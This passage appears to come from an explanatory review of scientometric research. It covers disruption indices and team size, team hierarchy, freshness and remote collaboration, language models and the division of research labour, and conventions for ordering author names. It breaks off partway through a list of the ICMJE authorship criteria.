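Huang and Xie's second approach was a new measure, the *one-reference disruption index* (1D). A researcher takes one of the paper's references, calculates the DI as if it were the only one, repeats this for the others and averages the results. For each reference, the score is

(*N* − 2*a*) / (*N* + *b*)

where *N* is the number of papers that cite the paper under study, *a* is the number of those that also cite the reference, and *b* is the number that cite the reference but not the paper. Adding a reference no longer enlarges a single shared denominator. To save computing time, Huang and Xie drew 30 references at random for each paper, with repeats allowed, instead of using the full list.

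Mean 1D rose with team size, from 0.19 for solo papers to 0.25 for papers with ten or more authors. This pattern held in all four broad scientific domains and in every decade from the 1950s to the 2010s. The size of the increase is uncertain because a supplementary figure on sampling error shows an increase of 0.019 rather than 0.06. The standard deviation between papers is about 0.15, so a difference of 0.06 would be moderate and one of 0.019 would be fairly slight.

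To validate 1D, Huang and Xie tested whether it could pick out papers that experts had recognised as breakthroughs. The six test sets were papers linked to the Nobel Prize, to the Lasker Awards in biomedicine and to the Turing Award in computing; milestone papers from the *Physical Review* journals; *Science* magazine's breakthroughs of the year; and papers that computer science conferences had honoured years later with "test of time" awards. The table gives the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen recognised paper scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

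| Recognised papers | Number tested | AUC of reference count | AUC of DI | AUC of 1D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing Award | 38 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Lasker Awards | 99 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Nobel Prize | 468 | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| *Physical Review* milestones | 270 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| *Science* breakthroughs | 318 | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.95 |
| Test of time awards | 276 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.94 |

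The 1D scores separate recognised papers from ordinary ones very well, while the DI does worse than chance on two of the six sets. Reference count performs poorly on all six, so 1D is not just a proxy for the length of the reference list.

The disruption score may partly measure how often other researchers cite a paper. Suppose 40% of the papers that cite a work also cite one of its references, and 100 other papers cite only the reference. If the work has 10 citations, 6 come from papers that do not cite the reference and 4 from papers that do, so its score against that reference is (6 − 4) / (10 + 100) = 0.018. If it has 1,000 citations, the score is (600 − 400) / (1,000 + 100) = 0.18, ten times as high, although the share of citing papers that also cite the reference is the same.

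More citations lower the score only when most of the papers citing the work also cite the reference. Most references in a very highly cited paper have too few citations for this to happen. James (2025), in *Measuring the Potential of Scientific Literature*, gives average citation counts of roughly 1,400 to 1,900 for Nobel-winning papers, depending on the field. If a paper has 1,500 citations and one of its references has only 50, at most 50 papers can cite both. The score against that reference is then at least (1,500 − 100) / 1,500 = 0.93, however heavily the paper relied on it.

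We would therefore expect a high AUC if 1D mainly reflected citations, since prize-winning papers have far more of them than ordinary papers. The same problem affects the comparison of team sizes, because larger teams attract more citations. A fair test would compare recognised papers with unrecognised ones, and large teams' papers with small teams' papers, at similar numbers of citations. Huang and Xie's supplement contains neither comparison. The original DI also moves away from zero as a paper gains citations, but it can become negative more easily than 1D because it considers all the references together.

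Lin and colleagues replied to Huang and Xie the same month, using the Nobel-winning sodium experiment as an example. Its DI is −0.55, but its 1D, the simple average of its scores against each reference, is +0.61. It scores −0.59 against the rubidium experiment it extended, which has more than 5,000 citations, and +0.89 against a paper on an earlier magnetic trap, which has about 350. The average gives both references the same weight, so many minor references can outweigh the most important one. Of the 107 Nobel papers with a negative DI, 106 have a positive 1D.

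Huang and Xie also define a version of 1D that weights references by their citations, but they report results only for the unweighted version. Weighting can change the sign of the average. Lin and colleagues give scores and approximate citation counts for four of the sodium paper's references, and the average of those scores is about +0.31 unweighted but about −0.34 when weighted by citations.

Lin and colleagues also found that an index can identify Nobel papers well without measuring disruption. On their sample, the DI had an AUC of 0.78 and 1D had 0.97. When they ignored the sign of the DI, its AUC rose to 0.89, even though this removed the distinction between disruptive and developmental work that the index was designed to make.

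Lin and colleagues' own evidence on team size has a similar weakness. In 9.4 million journal articles, they compared papers with the same number of references and found that papers by teams, especially teams of ten or more, were more likely than solo-authored papers to be in the bottom 5% for DI. Reference counts alone are therefore unlikely to explain why large teams produce strongly developmental work. But the comparison did not match papers by citations, which push scores towards both extremes. Large teams might also be overrepresented in the top 5%, and the reply doesn't report that comparison.

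As a further argument for large teams, Huang and Xie report that Nobel-winning papers had 6.45 authors on average, compared with 2.22 for papers from the same domains and decades. They give no median, so a few giant collaborations could account for the difference. Across the 468 Nobel papers in their award test, a gap of 4.23 authors per paper amounts to about 2,000 extra authors, and two collaborations of 1,000 people would supply that many. Even if the typical Nobel team is unusually large, a prize shows that a paper was important but not necessarily disruptive.

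### Where the rival analyses agree

The unadjusted DI falls as teams grow, and Huang and Xie reproduced this decline before arguing against it. When researchers keep the original index and control for other differences between papers, the remaining relationship with team size is very small. Petersen and colleagues found that the index rose by 9% of a standard deviation between 2 and 25 authors, while Leibel and Bornmann found that it fell by about 5% between 2 and 7. Reasonable changes of method have reversed the sign of differences this small.

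The larger rise under 1D is not a sound reason to favour large teams until someone shows that it holds among equally cited papers. Some critics, including Larrègue and Gingras (2026) in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, would reject all these results because they doubt that citation patterns can reveal innovation at all.

Like the 2019 study, the reanalyses describe teams that researchers chose to form, so they can't show what would happen if a funder changed team sizes. The averages for each team size also give a funder choosing between a team of two and a team of seven almost no information about how disruptive each team's papers are likely to be.

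## What about a team matters besides its size?

Two teams of five can work very differently. One may have a professor who plans everything and four assistants who carry out the plan, while the other has five equal partners. The members may be old colleagues in one building or strangers in five countries. Such features often change as teams grow, so they could explain some of the small decline in disruption with team size. Researchers have studied several of them, mostly using the disputed disruption index, though some of the evidence doesn't depend on it.

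### Flat and hierarchical teams

Xu, Wu and Evans (2022), in *Flat teams drive scientific innovation*, measured hierarchy with the *L ratio*, the share of a paper's authors who took a leading part in the work. A ten-person team with two leaders has an L ratio of 0.2. They collected 89,575 contributor statements from *PNAS*, *Nature*, *Science* and *PLOS ONE*, and grouped activities that the same people tended to do. The leading group consisted of conceiving, designing, supervising, interpreting and writing. Support included activities such as performing experiments, collecting data and commenting on drafts. The average L ratio was about 0.4.

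Most papers have no contributor statement, so Xu and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the L ratio for another 16.4 million papers from information such as the authors' career lengths and earlier publications. The predicted and actual ratios had a correlation of 0.66, so the predictions captured a little less than half of the variation.

Flatter teams had higher disruption scores and were more likely to write a paper in the top 10% for novelty, which measures whether a paper combines topics that rarely appear together. Their papers received fewer citations in the first ten years but more after 20. The L ratio still predicted these outcomes when Xu and colleagues compared papers by the same person and controlled for team size, career age and grants. They call its role "substantial", but give the estimates only in charts and a supplement.

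Hierarchy is hard to separate from size, because a single leader gives a team of two an L ratio of 0.5 and a team of ten an L ratio of 0.1. Xu and colleagues call a team hierarchical if its ratio is below 0.5, so a two-author team with at least one leader cannot count as hierarchical. They report that the share of hierarchical teams rose from 50% in 1950 to 70% in 2015, but growth in team size alone would have produced some of that rise. Their prediction model also uses team size as an input, so hierarchy and size are even harder to separate in the larger set of papers. The kind of project may matter too, since one that needs months of routine measurement will have more supporting members and may also be less novel. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the causes remain unclear.

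Other ways of measuring hierarchy give different results. *Not Just Large* (2026), a study of East Asian science, reports that flatter teams look more disruptive when the definition of leadership includes management and supervision, but research using a different definition has reached the opposite conclusion. The study also reports that teams are becoming flatter in every country it covers, while Xu and colleagues found growing hierarchy.

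*Team Power Dynamics and Team Impact* (2021) uses authors' career ages to measure how unevenly power is spread within a team. By this measure, larger computer science teams were less hierarchical. Hierarchy had a curved relationship with citations in four of the five fields studied, so the results don't support a simple rule that flatter teams are better.

### New and old collaborators

Zeng, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *The critical role of fresh teams in creating original and multi-disciplinary research*, examined whether it matters if team members have worked together before. They defined a team's *freshness* as the share of members who had never written a paper with any of the others. If two members of a four-person team are former coauthors and the other two are new to everyone, its freshness is 0.5. They calculated freshness for 482,566 papers published in the American Physical Society's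 journals between 1893 and 2010.

Mean disruption rose with freshness in teams of two, four and eight. As teams grew, disruption fell among those with no newcomers, as Wu and colleagues had found in 2019, but rose among completely fresh teams. The overall decline could therefore occur because large teams are rarely fresh. Only 4.6% of eight-author teams were completely fresh, compared with 54% of two-author teams.

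That scarcity also limits the evidence. The physics data contained 6,965 papers with eight authors, so only about 320 came from completely fresh teams. But Zeng and colleagues found consistent results in a larger set of computer science papers and in a chemistry journal. They report statistically significant differences but show the sizes only in charts, and with so many papers, even a very small difference can be significant.

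Fresh teams might score higher for other reasons. Their members tended to be earlier in their careers and to have published less, but the pattern remained when Zeng and colleagues compared teams with similar publication records. Their main analysis doesn't adjust for the length of reference lists, which also affects the index. They also point out that someone who already has an unusual problem may look for new people to help solve it. In that case, bringing strangers together would not make an ordinary project more original.

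### Teams spread across cities

*Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (Lin, Frey and Wu, 2022) compares teams working in one city with teams spread over several, using 20 million papers from 1960 to 2020 and 4 million patents from 1976 to 2020. It counts a work as disruptive if its disruption index (DI) is above zero. As the average distance between team members rose from zero to more than 600 km, the share of disruptive papers fell from 28% to 22%, and the share of disruptive patents fell from 67% to 55%.

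Most of this gap disappeared when Lin, Frey and Wu compared works by the same person and controlled for field, period, team size and several other differences. The adjusted share of disruptive papers was 20.4% for teams in one city and 19.5% for remote teams. For patents, the shares were 58.2% and 56.5%. (The adjusted comparison counts any team in two or more cities as remote, so the change of definition may explain part of the shrinkage.)

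A gap of 0.9 percentage points means one fewer disruptive paper in about 110, and a score just above zero is a low bar for a breakthrough. Remote teams also did worse on measures that don't use the DI, such as whether a paper introduced a new scientific concept.

The study's evidence about roles doesn't depend on the DI either. Lin and colleagues used contributor statements to follow 21,373 scientists who had worked in both same-city and remote teams. These scientists helped to conceive the research in 63% of their same-city papers but only 51% of their remote ones. They helped to write 60% of their same-city papers and 49% of their remote ones, and performed experiments in about the same share of each. Remote teams were also less likely to bring junior and senior researchers together to develop ideas. The chance that two remote coauthors both helped to conceive the work was 33% if they had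 equally many citations, and 23% if one had 10,000 times as many as the other. In same-city teams, this chance didn't vary with the difference in citations.

Lin and colleagues argue that early ideas are hard to put into words and develop best face to face. But teams may also recruit people from other cities for a particular skill, and a specialist who joins to run one analysis might have had no part in conceiving the project even if they worked next door. The adjusted estimates compare teams of similar size, so they don't show how much of the decline with size comes from distance.

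### Can a "synergy factor" explain the effect of size?

Zheng and Hou (2025), in *Synergy, not size*, claim that a "synergy factor" accounts for 75 to 85% of the relationship between team size and disruption in most disciplines. They analysed 14.3 million papers in 19 fields and inferred synergy from how common each team size is, but did not observe how well any team worked together.

For each field, they start with *L_g*, the number of papers with *g* authors. They then calculate the share of all authorships that belong to papers of that size:

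*p_g* = (*g* × *L_g*) / total authorships in the field

Zheng and Hou assume that researchers choose the team sizes that reward them most, so common sizes must be rewarding. They set the reward per person proportional to *p_g* and multiply it by the number of people to get the team's synergy:

*R*(*g*) = *z* × *p_g* × *g*

The constant *z* makes the average reward per person equal to 1. Finally, they fit a smooth curve to these values for each field and give each paper the curve's value for its number of authors.

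Suppose a field has 20 solo papers, 20 papers with two authors and 20 with three. It has 20 + 40 + 60 = 120 authorships, so *p_g* is 1/6 for solo papers, 1/3 for two-author papers and 1/2 for three-author papers. The constant *z* is about 2.57, and the synergy values before curve fitting are 0.43, 1.71 and 3.86. Three-author teams have nine times the synergy of solo authors, even though the field has equally many papers of each size and the calculation uses no information about cooperation.

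Zheng and Hou then use a *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of one variable's effect passes through another. They estimate how synergy changes with team size, and how disruption changes with synergy when team size stays the same. They multiply these two estimates to get the indirect effect, then compare it with the total effect of team size.

But all papers in a field with the same number of authors have the same synergy, *R*(*g*), so the data can't be used to compare equally large teams with different synergy. The regression can still produce an answer because it controls for team size as a straight line, while *R*(*g*) is a curve. If disruption falls steeply between one and three authors and then levels off, a curve will fit the data better than a straight line, and the better fit will show up as an effect of synergy. The logarithm of team size could "mediate" the effect in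 the same way. The 75 to 85% figure is therefore not evidence that cooperation explains the effect of team size.

A direct measure of cooperation would avoid this problem, but in observational data, the type of project could still affect both how well a team cooperates and how later papers cite its work. A mediation analysis would then wrongly attribute the effect of project type to cooperation.

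Zheng and Hou's results also vary by field, with shares of 74.8% for computer science, 81.5% for physics and 84.4% for biology. In art, history, political science and sociology, the direct and indirect effects ran in opposite directions. Their claim also depends entirely on a version of the disruption index with a five-year citation window and a threshold of five shared references. That version favoured large teams in Leibel and Bornmann's analysis.

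Zheng and Hou also found that papers with a "key author", someone in the top 10% of their field for past disruption, citations or output, had disruption scores (DI) 561% higher than other papers. The percentage is large because the other papers score close to zero. When Zheng and Hou matched papers on team size and other features, the difference in DI was 0.0149. Authors with a disruptive record raised DI by about that much, while highly cited authors lowered it by a similar amount.

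### Are language models changing how many people a project needs?

If a researcher with a language model can do work that used to require a colleague, projects may need fewer people. Bianchini and Coroama (2026), in *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*, looked for signs of this in 117,211 *PLOS ONE* papers from 2018 to 2025. The journal's authors report their contributions using CRediT, a standard list of 14 roles, which Bianchini and Coroama grouped into six tasks. They expected fewer people to work on each task. They also expected each person to cover fewer tasks, because language models can explain code or summarise an analysis for whoever takes over the next stage.

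They compared each year with 2022, because OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and adjusted for field, team size, international collaboration and the authors' experience. For five of the tasks, the table shows the average share of a team that took part and the adjusted change since 2022.

| Task | 2018–19 | 2024–25 | Adjusted change, 2022 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideation | 66.5% | 65.1% | −2.6 points |
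| Data and coding | 39.9% | 42.6% | about 0 |
| Execution | 67.7% | 65.7% | −0.9 points |
| Writing | 77.8% | 79.2% | −2.7 points |
| Coordination | 39.4% | 39.2% | −1.4 points |

In a ten-person team, a 2.6-point fall in the share of members working on ideation means 0.26 fewer people on that task, or about one fewer person for every four papers. Authors also took part in an average of 0.08 fewer of the six tasks in 2025 than in 2022, and coauthors' tasks overlapped slightly less.

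The trends in participation depend on the starting year. In 2024–25, a larger share of each team took part in writing and in data and coding than in 2018–19, even after adjustment, so the recent fall in participation in writing reversed only part of an earlier rise. Participation in ideation and execution shows the clearest decline from both starting points.

Newly formed teams account for most of the change since 2022. In these teams, participation in writing fell by 3.0 points and in ideation by 2.7, while established teams did not depart significantly from their earlier trend in any task. Bianchini and Coroama suggest that established teams have routines that are hard to change. However, they count a team as established only if exactly the same authors have published together before, so a single newcomer makes it new. By this definition, 87% of the papers came from new teams.

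Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, found a similar pattern in 137,120 papers with contributor statements. The average author reported 4.78 of 14 possible roles in 2022 and 4.56 in 2025. Coauthors' roles also became less alike, with a measure of their similarity falling from 0.379 to 0.357. The number of different roles per paper fell only slightly, so the main change was that fewer authors shared each role.

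This confirmation is weaker than it seems, because 94% of the papers came from *PLOS* journals and the two studies probably share most of their data. But Zheng and colleagues also used each paper's wording to estimate how much AI had helped write it. Papers with stronger signs of AI writing were more likely to report software and validation roles, even after controls for field, year and number of authors. This links roles to AI use more directly than publication date does, although teams that write software may also adopt AI writing tools sooner.

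### Why the timing doesn't establish the cause

ChatGPT became available to almost all researchers at once, which leaves no comparison group. Bianchini and Coroama therefore extended the trend from 2018 to 2021 and measured how far later years departed from it. Two of those four years fell during the COVID-19 pandemic. If lockdowns led more coauthors to help with writing, a return to normal habits would look like a decline caused by language models. Zheng and colleagues call their study descriptive and mention remote work after the pandemic and changes in funding as other possible causes. Bianchini and Coroama also say they can't establish cause, but they know of no other development that fits the size, timing and pattern of the changes.

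The mix of fields in the *PLOS ONE* sample also changed between 2018 and 2025. The number of engineering papers rose from 502 to 1,034, while the number in biochemistry, genetics and molecular biology fell from 2,581 to 1,160. Adjusting for field removes the average differences between fields, but not changes in the kinds of project that researchers in each field submit to the journal.

The pattern across tasks only partly supports the language-model explanation. Bianchini and Coroama expected the largest effects in data analysis, coding and writing, and a smaller effect on ideation. Participation in writing fell, but participation in ideation fell almost as much, and participation in data and coding was back at its 2022 level by 2025. The contrast between new and established teams doesn't show whether language models were the cause either, because established routines would slow the response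 to any change, including the end of the pandemic.

Neither study can show directly whether projects need fewer people. Both exclude solo papers, so if a researcher used a language model in place of their only coauthor, the paper would not appear in the data. Average team size in the *PLOS ONE* sample fell from 6.6 authors in 2018–19 to 6.2 in 2024–25, but Bianchini and Coroama do not attribute this to language models. A better test would record which teams used the models and for which tasks, and compare teams whose access differed for reasons unrelated to their projects.

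## What does a name's place in the author list reveal?

An author count doesn't show how the authors divided the work, so readers often look to the order of the names. They can interpret the order only if they know which convention the authors followed. Conventions differ between fields, and sometimes between papers in the same field.

### The main conventions

Papers in many fields list authors in descending order of contribution. Most researchers seem to approve of this. *Authorship ethics* (2021), an overview of research on authorship, cites a survey in which 86% of respondents supported it.

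In laboratory sciences, the first and last places in the author list matter most. According to a guide from Science Societies, the first author of a US biology paper is usually a graduate student or early-career researcher who did most of the hands-on work and wrote the first draft. The last author is the senior researcher who provided intellectual leadership and secured the funding. Middle authors made narrower contributions, such as specialist expertise or data collection, and their order follows no standard rule. The last author is the smallest contributor only when names are listed in descending order of contribution.

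Economists, mathematicians and particle physicists often list authors alphabetically. *Every Author as First Author* (2023), a tongue-in-cheek proposal to print all the names on top of one another, gives the usual reason: authors who agree on alphabetical order in advance still have to decide who did enough to be an author, but they never have to argue about who did more.

Machine learning mixes these conventions. In computer science, the first author usually leads the work and the last is often a senior adviser, but theorists tend to use alphabetical order. *Impact-Oriented Contextual Scholar Profiling using Self-Citation Graphs* (2023) examined how often papers by leading researchers in eight branches of computer science listed authors alphabetically. The share exceeded the rate expected by chance by 15 to 29 percentage points in theory and programming languages, and by 1 to 12 points in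 the other branches. A theoretical paper on machine learning could follow either convention.

Authors can also mark two or more of their names to show that they contributed equally. The best figures come from biomedicine, where *Trends in Equal-Contribution Authorship* (Xu, 2026) found 479,274 papers with such a mark between 2010 and 2024. The yearly total rose sharply after 2017 and reached 94,690 in 2024, though some of the rise may reflect better record-keeping by journals. Two authors shared the mark in 73% of the papers, and seven or more did in about 1%. Most marks were for joint first authors, and a smaller group near the end of the list were for joint senior authors.

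Some reports from frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, divide the names into groups such as "core contributors" and "contributors". A person's group then matters more than their position within it, since names within a group may be in alphabetical or random order.

### How common is alphabetical order?

Some lists are alphabetical by accident. If Jones did more work than Smith, "Jones and Smith" is correct under both descending and alphabetical order. Waltman (2012), in *An empirical analysis of the use of alphabetical authorship in scientific publishing*, estimated how often authors chose alphabetical order on purpose. The method assumes that any other rule produces every possible order equally often. With *n* authors there are *n*! possible orders (*n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1), so a list is alphabetical by chance with probability 1/*n*!. For papers with the same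 number of authors, the estimate is

intentional share = (alphabetical share − 1/*n*!) / (1 − 1/*n*!)

Suppose 80% of a field's two-author papers list their names alphabetically. Two names would be in alphabetical order by chance half the time, so the share of papers that use alphabetical order intentionally is (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 60%. The other 40% follow some other rule, and half of them, or 20% of all the papers, happen to be alphabetical.

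Across 19.6 million papers with at least two authors, the share that intentionally listed authors alphabetically fell from 8.9% in 1981 to 3.7% in 2011. In 2011, 15.9% of joint papers listed authors alphabetically, so more than three-quarters of those were in alphabetical order by chance. The table gives Waltman's figures for some of the fields that used alphabetical order most in 2007–2011.

| Field | Mean authors per joint paper | Alphabetical | Intentionally alphabetical |
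|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2.4 | 83.3% | 73.3% |
| Business and finance | 2.6 | 78.9% | 68.3% |
| Economics | 2.5 | 72.3% | 58.0% |
| Particle physics | 18.8 | 64.4% | 56.7% |
| Philosophy | 2.2 | 65.6% | 38.8% |
| Political science | 2.4 | 60.8% | 36.3% |
| Statistics and probability | 2.7 | 55.8% | 35.2% |
| Computer science theory and methods | 3.2 | 48.6% | 32.6% |

Even in economics, about one alphabetical author list in five was in that order by chance. Many economists also use more than one convention. *Perceptions of Scholars in the Field of Economics on Co-Authorship Associations* reports that 74% of survey respondents had ordered at least a few of their papers by contribution.

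Very long lists are often alphabetical too, but a strict test misses many of them. Only 2.7% of papers with more than 50 authors passed Waltman's test. When Waltman checked 30 of the failures by hand, 12 seemed to be alphabetical under slightly different rules, such as those for names beginning with "de" or "van". If that sample is typical, the true share is about 40%. *Large publishing consortia produce higher citation impact research* (2019) avoids the problem by counting how many neighbouring pairs of names are in alphabetical order. A random order would average 50%, but the 19 largest research consortia all averaged at least 84%.

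Newer figures suggest that the same fields still use alphabetical order, though less often. Fernandes and Cortez (2020), in *Alphabetic order of authors in scholarly publications*, studied leading journals in 27 fields and found strong use in economics, mathematics and business, and some tendency towards it in five others. *Order and disorder*, a newsletter analysis of papers with five or more authors from 2010 to 2024, reports a decline even in economics and mathematics. Just over 10% of the mathematics papers were alphabetical, compared with almost none in biomedicine. The mathematics figure isn't comparable with Waltman's 73%, because most joint papers in mathematics have only two or three authors.

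In some fields, some papers list authors alphabetically while others tend to put senior people last. *Dilemmas and trade-offs in the diffusion of conventions* (2025) studied non-experimental fundamental physics and estimated that authors chose alphabetical order for 56% of two-author papers. The last author had the longer career in 54% of all two-author papers and the first author in 40%, a gap of 14 percentage points. Surnames should be unrelated to career length, so the gap probably comes from the 44% of papers that followed another rule. Among those papers, it would be about 14/0.44 = 32 points.

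### Who writes the paper?

Pei, Yang and Wu (2025), in *Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams*, estimated who wrote what without asking the authors. They used 1.6 million files written in LaTeX, a typesetting system common in mathematics, physics and computer science. LaTeX users often define *macros*, personal shorthand commands for symbols or phrases they use often, and carry them from one paper to the next. If a macro in a joint paper also appears in a coauthor's earlier papers, the method attributes it to that person. If several coauthors have used it before, they share the credit. A person's estimated share of the writing is their number of attributed macros divided by the total for the paper.

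A second version of the study, *Writing Patterns Reveal a Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams* (Yang, Pei and Wu, 2025), appeared two months later. The team was the same, but Yang had moved from second place to first, and a note now marked Yang and Pei as equal contributors. Anyone who cites the study by its first author will name a different person depending on the version.

The researchers illustrate the method with a 2012 paper by Huber and Lindner. It contained 8 macros from Huber's earlier work and 40 from Lindner's, so the estimated shares are 8/48 = 1/6 for Huber and 40/48 = 5/6 for Lindner. But Lindner had used 195 different macros over 48 papers, while Huber had used only 26 over 42. Someone who uses so many more macros will put more of them in the same amount of text, so the method may exaggerate Lindner's share.

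The method estimated how much each author wrote in 730,914 joint papers. First authors wrote the most, and authors later in the list wrote less, except that last authors in large teams wrote more than middle authors. The decline was steep in computer science and almost absent in economics, as the two fields' author-order conventions would suggest.

First authors also had a larger share of their macros in technical sections, such as methods and results, while last authors had a larger share of theirs in conceptual sections, such as the introduction and discussion. These shares show how each person divided their own writing, not who wrote most of a section. Suppose a first author has 40 macros in a paper, 10 of them in the introduction, and a last author has 8, with 4 in the introduction. The last author is more focused on the introduction, with half of their macros there compared with a quarter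 of the first author's, but the first author still has more macros in it.

The researchers checked their estimates against 1,276 contributor statements, the published notes in which authors report who did what. Of the people the macros identified as writers, 88% were listed as writers in the statements (the *precision*). The macros found 69% of the people who reported writing (the *recall*). Random picking would also be right often, because most authors report some writing. In Bianchini and Coroama's sample from *PLOS ONE*, nearly four-fifths of the average team did. If that also held for the *PLOS ONE* papers in this check, picking authors at random would have given a precision of almost 80%, compared with 92% for the macros. The statements also record only whether a person wrote, so they can't confirm estimates of how much.

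A more direct test used editing histories from Overleaf, a website for writing LaTeX documents together. The correlation between macros and edits was 0.50, but the test covered only two papers and 14 author records, and the result was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level (*p* = 0.07). The researchers also treat the decline with author order as validation of the method. That is reasonable if author order is already known to reflect writing, but then the decline can't also be independent evidence that it does.

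Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the method may be biased against junior authors, who have fewer earlier papers from which to collect macros. This strengthens the result for first authors, who are often junior but are still found to write the most. It weakens the finding that last authors write more than middle ones, because last authors tend to be senior and have had longer to build a recognisable set of macros.

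### Who does the other work?

Assraf and Fire (2025), in *Behind the Byline*, studied other research tasks as well as writing, using contributor statements from 403,000 articles in *PLOS ONE* and the *Nature* journals. Their software sorted the statements into the 14 roles of CRediT, the standard list that Bianchini and Coroama also used. In a hand check of 100 articles, the software classified about 94% of tasks correctly.

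First authors reported 1.5 times as many kinds of task as second authors, and 1.65 times as many as last authors. Software, investigation and formal analysis were most common near the start of the list, while supervision and obtaining funding became more common towards the end. Authors in eighth place or later were more than twice as likely as first authors to report supervision. These task counts don't measure effort, since a year of experiments and an afternoon of proofreading each add one task.

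The most active author in a team of two reported 2.3 times as many tasks as the least active, and in a team of 20 the ratio was 4.7. Assraf and Fire see this as evidence that a small core of people does much of the work in large teams. But some of the increase is expected from team size alone, because the highest and lowest of 20 numbers are usually further apart than two numbers are, even when all the numbers come from the same distribution.

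Assraf and Fire also trained a model to predict whether each author had each of 14 roles, and its predictions were right 84% of the time. The average author reported about 3.6 roles, so a model that always answered "no" would be right about 75% of the time, which matches the study's baseline. The trained model reduced errors per author from about 3.5 to 2.2. It also had information that an author list doesn't provide, including how many roles each person had reported, so the 84% doesn't measure how well a reader could guess someone's work from position alone.

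The most relevant evidence for machine learning comes from code. In *Code Contribution and Credit in Science*, Brown, Slaughter and Weber (2025) matched papers' authors with accounts on GitHub, the code-sharing site. About 94% of their full dataset came from Papers with Code, a site that linked papers, mostly in machine learning, to their software. In a filtered set of 19,900 papers with 3 to 11 authors, they checked which authors had made at least one *commit*, a saved change to the project's code.

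| Place in the author list | Share who contributed code |
|---|---|
| First | 69.8% |
| Middle | 9.7% |
| Last | 7.6% |

The average paper had 4.8 authors, 2.8 of them in the middle. Adding the expected numbers of first, middle and last authors who coded (0.70 + 2.8 × 0.097 + 0.08) gives about 1.05 per paper, and two-thirds of these are first authors. The true shares are probably somewhat higher in every position, because the matching model missed some authors' accounts. Commits also don't always show who wrote the code, since one person may upload several people's work. But errors of this kind can't easily explain such a large difference between first authors and everyone else.

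### How readers use author order

Henry Sauermann and Carolin Haeussler surveyed more than 6,000 corresponding authors. According to *Contribution statements and author order on research studies still leave readers guessing* (2017), a Georgia Tech announcement, respondents found contributor statements helpful for learning which skills each person had brought, but still relied on author order to judge who did how much and who deserved most credit. Only a minority found the statements more useful than the order.

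Relying on author order is risky. Sauermann and Haeussler compared it with contribution statements in more than 12,000 articles and found that the two often disagreed. Fernandes and Cortez add that order was a less reliable guide when a paper had many authors. Some teams may give the prominent places to people who did the empirical work, and others to people who supplied the ideas. Sauermann said that many scientists believe they know how to interpret author order, but when pressed, "it's not clear at all".

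### The advantage of an early surname

Alphabetical order is meant to treat authors equally, but the first name gets more attention. Many citations shorten a long author list to the first surname and "et al.", which repeatedly leaves out people whose names come later in the alphabet. Ray and Robson (2016) recall in *Certified Random* that someone once recommended a "wonderful paper" by "Banerjee et al." to the economist Debraj Ray, who had co-written it.

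Researchers disagree about how much alphabetical ordering affects careers. Weber (2018), in *alphabetical name ordering is discriminatory and harmful to collaborations*, finds the evidence of discrimination convincing. But Yuret, in *Does alphabetization significantly affect academic careers?*, compared the surnames of full professors in nine fields and found no excess of early initials in the fields that list authors alphabetically. *Dragon Kill Points*, a recent paper on dividing credit, cites one study that found an effect on career success and another that found little or no effect on citations. These results don't necessarily conflict, because an early surname could bring more recognition without changing who becomes a full professor.

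Choosing the order at random would share the advantage of coming first, but readers could mistake a random order for a ranking. Ray and Robson therefore proposed *certified random order* in the *American Economic Review* in 2018. Coauthors toss a coin and print the symbol ⓡ between their names to show that the order is random, and anyone citing the paper keeps the symbol. Two coauthors then have an equal chance of coming first, whatever their surnames.

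The symbol also makes other lists more informative. When alphabetical order is the norm, an economist called Adams who did nearly all the work can't show it by coming first, because Adams would be first anyway. If authors with similar contributions use ⓡ, a list without the symbol can indicate that the first author did far more. In Ray and Robson's two-author model, certified random order would spread by itself in a field where alphabetical order was dominant.

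The American Economic Association now lets coauthors list their names in random order. *ⓡ Random Order of Author Names* requires a signed form from every coauthor. One risk, which the association acknowledges in a summary of the proposal, is that authors could pretend to randomise while putting the earliest surname first. A single paper can't reveal this. The association's example citation, Bari ⓡ Malik ⓡ Meki ⓡ Quinn, is alphabetical, but a fair draw will put four names in that order one time in 24. Only an excess of alphabetical lists across many papers would be suspicious.

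### Reading an author list

A reader first has to work out whether the authors chose alphabetical order, which is easier to tell from a longer list. Suppose 2% of papers in a field are intentionally alphabetical. Among two-author papers, another 49% will be alphabetical by chance, so only about 4% of alphabetical lists (2/51) are intentional. Among six-author papers, chance adds only 0.14%, so about 94% of alphabetical lists are intentional. In a field that normally uses alphabetical order, a list that breaks it often indicates unequal contributions.

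The table gives the most reasonable inference for each position once the convention is clear.

| Convention | First | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descending contribution | Contributed most | Contributed less than the people before them | Contributed least |
| Laboratory science | Did most of the hands-on work | Had a narrower part, with little meaning in the exact position | Led the group and often obtained the funding |
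| Alphabetical order | No inference | No inference | No inference |
| Machine learning, when not alphabetical | Probably led the work and wrote code | Probably had a narrower part | Often a senior adviser who wrote little or no code |
| Certified random order | Contribution similar to the others' | Contribution similar to the others' | Contribution similar to the others' |

An equal-contribution mark overrides the order among the people who share it, but says nothing about how they compare with everyone else.

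Even a reliable ranking doesn't show how much more one author contributed than another. The first of three authors may have done 40% of the work or 90%, so formulas that turn position into credit rest on an assumption about the split. Inferences from position also hold only on average. In Brown and colleagues' data, three in ten first authors had no detected commits, so a hiring committee that assumed every first author had written the code would often be wrong.

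## What do authorship rules and contributor statements add?

If a committee can't tell from the order of the names who did the work, it can use authorship rules, which set a minimum for being listed on a paper, and contributor statements, which describe what each author did. Both depend on authors applying the rules and reporting their work honestly.

### Who qualifies as an author?

The best-known rules come from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). Under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author must do all four of the following:

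- contribute substantially to the study's conception or design, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting the data
- draft the text or review it critically for important intellectual content
- approve the final version
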